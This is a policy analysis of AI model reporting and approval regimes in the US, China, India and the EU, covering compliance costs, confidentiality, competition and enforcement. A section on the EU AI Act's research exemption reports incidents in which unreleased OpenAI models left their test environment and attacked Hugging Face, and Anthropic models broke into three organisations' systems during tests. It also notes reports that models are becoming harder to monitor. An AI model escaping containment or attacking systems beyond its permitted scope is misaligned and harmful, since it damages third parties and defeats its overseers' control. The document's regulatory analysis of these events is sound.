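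Suppose a developer decided in March to start a training run in August. It would notify BIS by 15 April and, if BIS sent questions that day, answer them by 15 May, about three months before training began. This is far earlier than a disclosure duty tied to release would require. But if the developer decided on 16 April to start training at once, it might not have to notify BIS until 15 July. MIRI (2024), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that companies should report unplanned runs promptly, such as within a week. It also worried that developers might start risky runs just after filing a report.

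The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 reported, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost each company about $67,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly $100 million cost of one training run at the threshold.

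### How the law protected the reports

Three laws limited what officials could do with a company's answers:

- Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing confidential information that it collects under the Act, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential, so they wouldn't have to argue for each trade secret separately.
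- The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority. The penalties include prison and dismissal. This is the law that Justice O'Connor relied on in the Monsanto case.

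AI developers therefore had the explicit promise of secrecy that Monsanto lacked before 1972, but the promise had an exception for national defence, and the president decided when it applied. The Supreme Court's argument that Monsanto had accepted the terms applies less well to AI developers. Monsanto got permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, whereas the developers had to report without getting anything in return.

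Criminal penalties deter officials from leaking but do little to stop hackers. The software trade association SIIA (2024) objected to sending sensitive material by email and reasonably suggested a secure online portal. Encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection if an intruder can read the whole inbox.

The technology trade association CCIA (2024) wanted the rule to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for an exemption in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act probably covered most of the material already, but saying so in the rule would have spared companies from having to defend their reports each time someone requested them.

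MIRI agreed that the reports would be extremely sensitive, but didn't think this justified asking for too little. It proposed three tiers of secrecy. The strictest would cover algorithmic secrets and the location of model weights, the second would allow selected agencies to see the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the third would let the least sensitive information circulate more freely. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask about new training techniques, unpublished breakthroughs, internal forecasts and employees who had recently left. A government file with all of that for every leading developer would be worth stealing, so the case for these extra questions depends heavily on whether BIS could keep the answers safe.

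### Arguments over cost and coverage

SIIA, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all said that BIS's estimate of 333 hours was too low, though none offered its own figure. The Chamber gave the most concrete reason, which was that each report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand, as well as from the lawyers who support them. BIS may well have underestimated the work, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost in the example above would be about $670,000 a year, which is still small for a company training frontier models.

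The Chamber asked for annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted annual or six-monthly ones. Annual reports would have undermined the purpose of the rule. A company that filed each January and described its plans for the next six months could plan a model in July, train it in August and release it in December without telling BIS first. MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right and anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. CCIA's proposal to let a company simply confirm that a cluster it had already reported was still running was a better way to save work.

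SIIA also worried about start-ups. BIS had certified that the rule wouldn't significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations, because small firms rarely have enough computing power to reach the thresholds. This was hard to dispute in 2024, since BIS said the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the definition of a small business fits AI poorly. It has a revenue ceiling of $47 million, so a laboratory with a billion dollars from investors and no product on sale could count as small. The paperwork would be a nuisance for that laboratory but wouldn't keep it out of the market.

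The threshold was a bigger problem. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, argued that counting computing operations could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. MIRI, which supported the rule, accepted that the measure was imperfect but thought it the best one available. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and would avoid the reporting requirement that applied to the first developer.

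MIRI proposed updating the threshold regularly, which could mean lowering it. A lower threshold would cover the followers, but also smaller developers and more open-source projects, as Omaar feared.

Other advocacy groups wanted the government to go further. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

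### What the government collected

Few details of what developers reported are public. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that developers had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned. It doesn't name the companies or say how many there were. SIIA's comments suggest that the January survey also covered benchmark scores, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. By then the department was also testing some unreleased models itself, under separate, voluntary agreements with two developers.

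Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, filed a freedom-of-information request for the reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any others. The request went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a different part of the Commerce Department from the bureau that ran the survey. An answer was due in August 2024, but the request's public page lists it as awaiting a response. The request therefore doesn't show whether Exemption 4 would protect the reports.

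President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS hadn't issued a final rule by then, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*, so quarterly reporting never started. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place. The administration could have used section 705 again in 2026, but chose a formally voluntary programme. A future president might not be able to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that most of the Defense Production Act's powers would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would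 extend them by five years.

### Effects on competition

Developers had to report to BIS but didn't have to wait for an answer, so they avoided the review delay that is the most expensive problem for device makers. A developer could release a model the day after filing, or even while BIS was still writing its questions. No company lost sales to a compulsory review period, and officials couldn't demand concessions in exchange for approval. The government had other ways to put pressure on a developer, but section 4.2 didn't add a veto.

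A leak was probably the most serious commercial risk. Under the proposed rule, one office would have known the training plans of every leading American developer up to six months ahead. A competitor that saw those plans could have estimated when a new model would arrive, then brought forward its own launch or signed customers to long contracts first.

The reports could also have affected government contracts. The Federal Register notice says the information would help officials decide which models were secure enough for defence products and whether to support developing specific types of model. A developer with a strong security report might have gained an advantage in that market. Officials should consider security when choosing a supplier, but a losing company would have found it hard to challenge a decision based on confidential filings.

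The proposed rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States, so most foreign developers fell outside it. This gave foreign companies a small cost advantage. To reduce the gap in information about foreign developers, the 2023 order required Commerce to propose separate rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers that trained large models on their machines.

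Secrecy also removed most of the possible benefits for competition. Customers couldn't use the test results to compare an unknown developer with a famous one, and developers couldn't learn from each other's failures as drug companies do. The order's stated policy was to promote a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" in which small developers could thrive. The reporting duty didn't apply to most small developers, but it did little else to help them.

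There is no public evidence that the requirement changed any company's sales, prices or release dates, or that a report leaked. The trade groups predicted burdens but didn't identify a firm that had delayed or abandoned a product after the January survey. The lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the effects were small, because the duty was in force for only about a year. The government also never published a list of the companies that reported, so researchers can't compare the developers that had to report with those that didn't.

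## Registration in China and the permission rule India withdrew

China's rules for generative AI resemble the American reporting requirement on paper. Companies must file information, and the article that creates the duty doesn't mention approval. In practice, officials test a chatbot before the public can use it and don't accept the filing until they are satisfied. In March 2024, India explicitly told companies to get permission, but it withdrew the rule two weeks later.

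### How a filing became an approval

China's algorithm registry began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. A company had to file a few details and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise infers from this deadline that the government intended a simple registration after launch. Bit Wise studied the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

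China's legally binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from July 2023, use the same registry. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The phrase covers typical chatbots and image generators, and possibly some products meant only for businesses, since officials seem to read it broadly. The article has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a two-person start-up with a public chatbot has the same duties as Alibaba.

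The legal wording had hardly changed since 2022, but the procedure had. The ordinary algorithm filing is still largely a formality. For a public-facing product, however, officials then require a separate large-model filing, which works like this:

- The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
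- It creates test accounts so that provincial officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can try the model before the public does.
- The provincial office passes the filing up to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number if it accepts the model, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies.
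- If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the test set has more than 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. There are also at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by the national standards committee SAC/TC260, sets out the underlying requirements and also calls for a security assessment of the hardware and software that a model depends on. Companies therefore know what to prepare, but the CAC hasn't published the questions its own testers ask.

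Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding their acceptance. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, because officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again. But a company that is never rejected has no decision to challenge, and some may keep adjusting and resubmitting for a long time.

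The lawyers interviewed disagreed on whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents, and some said that the CAC pays outside firms to do the testing. They also said the process was changing every few months, so details from 2024 may be out of date.

### How many services got through

Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, gives the regulator's early totals. Later totals come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The right-hand column counts products that run on someone else's filed model. These products need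 only a lighter local registration.

| End of | Services with a full filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. This is strong evidence that an approval requirement need not limit a market to a few suppliers. There are fewer competing companies than services, though, because one company can file several (Alibaba has separate filings for its Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models). The totals are also cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

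Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* gives a much larger figure of 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025. That figure probably comes from the ordinary algorithm registry, because only 346 services had completed the large-model filing by 31 March, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Many of the tools may serve businesses or run on another company's model, so the gap doesn't mean that nine in ten failed the harder review.

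The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the total of 1,245 came from 1,300 applicants or 5,000. The closest thing to a failure rate is an estimate by the Chinese news outlet 36kr, cited by Bit Wise. In May 2024, 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them publicly. Even if none of those 60 had registered, more than 100 other models had no filing. Some of their developers were presumably waiting or selling only to businesses, and others may have given up.

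Easier rules may explain some of the growth since then. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. But demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, so we can't tell from the totals how much the promise helped.

### Waiting times and smaller firms

Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with filings, estimates that the full filing takes three to six months and the lighter registration two to three. The firm has some reason to make filing sound difficult, and the CAC doesn't appear to publish waiting times. The estimate is still plausible, since a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models.

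If a frontier model leads its market for six months, as in the earlier comparison with heart implants, a filing that takes three to six months would use up at least half of that lead. The delay harms competition between Chinese developers less if they all wait equally long, but a company that waits three months gets a large advantage over one that waits six.

Bit Wise suggests that some developers may focus on business customers, or launch abroad first, while they wait for a filing. A large company with a cloud division can easily do both, but a start-up whose only product is a consumer app for Chinese users can't, so the wait probably hurts the start-up more. This is an inference from how the rule works, since there are no published waiting times by company size.

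Small firms can avoid most of the burden by building on a model that already has a filing. They submit simpler documents and deal only with the provincial office. In the first ten months of 2026, companies registered 520 applications this way and completed 497 full filings.

The arrangement resembles data sharing under American pesticide law, except that the start-up pays through the price of using the model and neither side needs an arbitrator. But the start-up becomes a customer of a company that may also be its competitor. If the model's owner raises prices, the start-up can switch to another filed model, and with more than a thousand filed services it should have some choice. Training its own model would mean going through the full review.

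### Apple's wait

Foreign suppliers face a further obstacle because China restricts foreign AI technology. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the market, explains in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* how to design a product around an already-filed model. Apple took a version of this approach.

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for phones and computers. In February 2025 Apple and Alibaba announced that Alibaba's models would support it in China. By June the applications had stalled at the CAC, according to The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*, which relays a Financial Times report. The report's two unnamed sources blamed tension between China and the United States.

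The CAC registered Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, more than a year after that report. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026) lists it among seven newly registered phone services, alongside others from Huawei, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung. Apple then needed the industry ministry to update its phones' network licences. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the ministry's records for Apple's folding phone now include the filing numbers of the AI models on it.

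Apple plans to launch a reduced version of Apple Intelligence in China in December 2026. The AI version of Siri won't be available at first, some image tools will be missing and text generation will be limited, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

Alibaba clearly gained, since it became a supplier to a company that makes its own models elsewhere. Chinese phone makers may have gained too. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) expect the launch to bring more competition to the world's largest smartphone market, which implies there was less competition while Apple waited. However, nobody has measured how many phone sales Apple lost, and Huawei's phone service appeared in the same July notice as Apple's. If the Financial Times' sources were right, an official can use a safety filing to delay a foreign company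 for reasons unrelated to its product.

### Censorship and safety testing

Much of the burden that registration places on Chinese developers comes from censorship. The Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes control of information as the government's top priority and finds that providers have lighter pre-release duties for other risks. The 2023 measures prohibit content that conflicts with "core socialist values". All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected the CAC's tests to focus mainly on content.

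This makes China's waiting times a poor guide to the burden of testing models for cyber or biological risks. A company preparing for the CAC compiles lists of forbidden words and trains its model to refuse political questions. If an official still finds a prohibited answer, the company has to retrain the model, and there is always another way to phrase a sensitive question. This work is useful mainly in China, unlike a safeguard that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, which is useful in every country. That especially hurts foreign developers.

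Some of the delay would remain even if officials tested only for safety, because they would need time with each model. The wait would depend heavily on how many products the rule covered. If one review took an official two weeks (an assumed figure), the 133 services that the CAC accepted in September and October 2026 would have kept about 30 officials busy full-time. The Commerce Department estimated that the American rule proposed in 2024 would cover at most 15 companies, so even a thorough review of their models would need far fewer people.

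In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) cites China's experience to warn against American proposals for approval before release. Loesel fears that a condition about cyber safeguards would gradually turn into conditions about political speech. China's experience is good evidence that officials can turn a filing into an approval without a new law, but weaker evidence that safety rules drift into censorship, because the Chinese measures controlled content from the start.

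### New categories and a promised law

China has extended the system to the phone services and to AI that imitates human companionship or conversation. Rules on the latter took effect in July 2026, and the CAC accepted one such service in September or October.

Enforcement has also become more visible. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, roughly nine times the number of services and applications on the official lists at the end of June. A product can be filed and still break other rules, so this is not a count of suppliers that ignored the filing system. But it suggests that the official lists omit some of the AI products available in China.

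China still has no general AI law. Its economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one. It repeated this on 3 November and promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These are statements of intent, and the 2023 measures still apply. A law that set a deadline for the CAC's decision and required it to give reasons would help small companies most, since they are least able to wait or to ask officials what went wrong.

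### India's two weeks

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory on 1 March 2024, ahead of national elections. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces the advisory to an answer about the prime minister that Google's Gemini chatbot had given a journalist. As in China, the immediate concern was political content.

The advisory told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly unreliable. They also had to report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *Under-Testing AI Models*. The advisory wasn't a statute, so compliance was formally voluntary, but the permission requirement and the deadline made it hard for companies to ignore.

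India's permission rule didn't make clear whom it covered. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that the ministry hadn't defined terms such as "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet". Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have called any of them unreliable. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the rule a "rushed foray" into regulation.

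Start-ups and their supporters worried that start-ups would need permission for every product and would have to do testing to get it. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (*AI Models in India to Require Govt Approval; What are the Implications?*). The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt, according to the Lokmat Times (2024).

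The minister announced that exemption on social media after the advisory had come out, so a start-up's investors couldn't be sure that officials would follow the post rather than the document. If the advisory itself had contained the exemption, it might have helped start-ups, because only their largest competitors would have had to wait for permission. The exemption did nothing for a start-up whose product ran on a large company's model, since the start-up might have had to wait until that company got permission.

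On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reports that platforms no longer needed permission but still had to label unreliable models. The ministry also dropped the status reports. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the quick withdrawal as a sign of flexibility. That is fair, although the ministry could have avoided the alarm by defining its terms and including the exemption in the first version.

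The start-ups were predicting the effects of a rule that lasted 14 days, so their complaints are evidence of alarm, not of lost products or sales. The scope of China's rule was also unclear, yet hundreds of companies filed. They had a published standard, a list of documents and a local office to send them to, and any company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public had little choice but to file. Indian start-ups had none of that guidance, but they could protest publicly and expect the government to respond before the election.

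## The European Union's AI Act: notification and model reports

A developer in the European Union can release a model without official permission, whereas Chinese developers must wait for a filing number. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their most powerful models, in some cases before training starts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to test those models, fine their developers and ask them to take a model off the market. The main legal dispute is whether any of these rules or powers apply to a model that a company is still testing.

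### What developers owe, and when

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is located. The American rule proposed in 2024 would not have covered most foreign developers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

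| When | What the developer of a systemic-risk model does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it | Notifies the Commission | Law |
| Throughout | Assesses and reduces risks, secures the model, reports serious incidents | Law |
| Throughout | Keeps technical documentation up to date and hands it over on request | Law |
| Around market launch | Sends the Commission a safety report on the model | Commitment by companies that signed the Code of Practice |

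Article 52 of the AI Act sets the two-week deadline. If a developer decides on 1 March to start a training run in June that will use 3 × 10^25 operations, it already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by 15 March. The American rule proposed in 2024 wouldn't have covered this run.

The notification has to show only that the model meets the threshold, so it should be short. In it, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This allows the rule to cover small but capable models that a fixed threshold would exclude, but it also makes the rule less predictable for small developers. A developer that disagrees with a designation has to wait six months before asking for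 a reassessment, and by then a better model may have replaced the one in dispute.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. Competitors would learn about upcoming models if the list named those still in training, but the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes the list.

The documentation duties also apply to general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which the most sensitive information goes to the narrowest audience. Authorities can see the technical file, companies that build products on the model get a separate set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models that meet certain conditions don't have to prepare the first two unless the model poses systemic risk.

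The AI Act entitles a start-up that builds on someone else's model to information that a large supplier might otherwise refuse to give. The start-up can also report a supplier that breaks the rules, using a channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

According to the European Commission, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This favours incumbents slightly, since a newcomer has to comply from its first release, but few customers will still want a two-year-old model.

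### The Code of Practice

The Act tells developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without explaining exactly how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. It is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Signatories promise to send a safety document called a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company judges this itself, so the promise doesn't require regulatory approval.

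Some of the report's contents would interest a competitor. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes two of the measures. One requires the company to describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models. The other requires a high-level description of the techniques and assets the company intends to use over the next six months to develop the model further. The proposed American rule also covered the next six months. Competitors that exchanged such plans directly could breach EU competition law.

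Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in July 2025. Like any other company that doesn't sign, it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for more detailed information.

The Code is therefore voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it faces extra paperwork, though not a delayed launch. A company with Meta's resources can easily handle that work, but a small developer may find it easier to sign than to design its own method of compliance and defend it to officials.

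### Who may see the material

The Act's confidentiality rule (*Article 78*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets and source code, except in cases covered by the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as whistleblowing about wrongdoing. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it.

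The American reporting requirement had no comparable duty to delete. Deletion prevents later leaks and keeps officials from building up a history of every developer's methods. But officials could be imprisoned under the American law for wilful disclosure, while Article 78 has no penalty of its own and relies on other EU and national laws.

The confidentiality rule still allows authorities to share the material. National authorities can exchange confidential information with the Commission, and the Commission and EU member states can share it, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have agreed to keep it confidential.

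Outside experts can also see some of a developer's confidential information. The AI Office can appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to evaluate a model. These experts have a duty not to repeat what they learn, but they could still use it in their own research or in a later industry job. The Commission could limit this risk by giving each expert access only to the part of a model that they are testing.

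### The powers since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish a company for ignoring them. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how a company assesses its risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says these talks are still its "first tool of choice".

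If talking doesn't work, the Commission now has three further steps:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- If the answers aren't enough, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.
- It can ask the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

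The European Commission's *Article 93* lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures that the Commission "may request", although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the limit of its power. Scannell is closer to the truth about enforcement, since officials can't switch off a model themselves and would use fines to pressure a company that refused a request. He also doubts that a restriction would matter if the model remained available on the internet, which is a serious problem with open-weight models.

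The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $68 billion, that is about $2 billion. The €15 million figure applies to every company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover. The Commission can fine less than the maximum, but an investor in a small developer has to consider the worst case.

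The Act's notification and reporting rules don't make developers wait before releasing a model, so they avoid the main drawback of the Chinese system. But developers can't be sure whether the Commission will object after launch, so a cautious company might informally ask officials for reassurance before release. Large companies with Brussels offices can do that more easily.

The AI Office has few people for this work, so it will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

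### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had meant its models to operate outside the tests, and the incidents exposed a gap in the Act that lawyers had already noticed.

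The Act contains two research exemptions, both reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

On a plain reading, Article 2(8) exempts the two incidents from the Act because the companies were testing. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market launch. Lawmakers included the exemption to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Laboratories would run fewer experiments if they had to satisfy regulators before each one.

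Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act covers much internal use. One of the arguments for this has three steps:

1. The Act says that a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use in the Union.
2. A recital, which is an explanatory passage at the start of the law, says that when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
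3. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use it inside a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools.

A model could therefore legally count as on the market before any customer has seen it. But the same recital weakens this argument by excluding models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If only staff in California use the model, it is also hard to call this use "in the Union", although the Act has a separate provision for systems whose output is used in the Union.

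The exemption for scientific research is narrower than it looks. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a company that uses AI agents at scale to build its next commercial model is doing product research. The analogy is helpful but doesn't bind a court.

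Even if Pistillo is right about internal use, that doesn't settle whether the Act covers what happened in the summer. Apollo Research accepts that work before any deployment, internal or external, falls outside the Act. A company that runs a model in a sealed environment to see what it can do is testing the model rather than using it. The provision on real-world testing might help the Commission, since the models did affect real systems, but the companies hadn't planned a real-world test.

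The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this wasn't enough for legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

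The Commission may find it easier to rely on the duty to manage risks throughout a model's life, which applies to developers of systemic-risk models and, according to the Code, covers development before launch. If a company later sells the model it was testing, officials could argue that its risk assessment had been inadequate even before launch. This wouldn't work for a model that the company never releases. The notification duty can begin before a model exists, which also suggests that the Act covers at least some activity before launch.

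The outcome matters for competition because a broad exemption would favor developers that keep their models secret. A developer that releases each model as soon as it is ready has to document it and answer questions about it, while a competitor that keeps its best model for its own engineers would have no such duties for that model and could still use it to build the next one. Incumbents can afford to hold back a model for longer than start-ups can.

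### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials and politicians disagree on how well disclosure worked in July. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies informed EU officials about the incidents. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. Both accounts can be true, since a company can tell the Commission without telling Parliament.

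The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August it formally used its new powers for the first time, requesting information from model developers. More than 30 companies worldwide received requests, according to MLex. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their legal duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

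OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relays a Euronews report. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

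Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the Commission may be considering the easier route described above. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a decision to open the investigations.

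Nearly five months had passed since the first incident. If a frontier model leads its market for about six months, an order to withdraw it could easily arrive after most customers have switched to another model. The threat of a fine lasts longer, because the Commission can still fine a company for how it handled a model it no longer sells.

### Small developers, European launches and Mistral

The EU's computing threshold covers smaller projects than the American ones do. If training with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, as an earlier estimate put it, and cost rises in proportion to computing power, a model at the EU threshold costs about $10 million, which many more start-ups can raise. Notification would cost them little, but continuing to assess risks, secure the model and answer officials could take up a noticeable share of such a budget.

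The threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so a company with a single large model and no sales has the same core duties as Google. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends several measures that ease burdens on small businesses to companies that have just outgrown the official definition. This reduces the kind of sudden increase in obligations as companies grow that worried critics of California's law. It matters less for a frontier developer, whose main duties depend on its model rather than its size.

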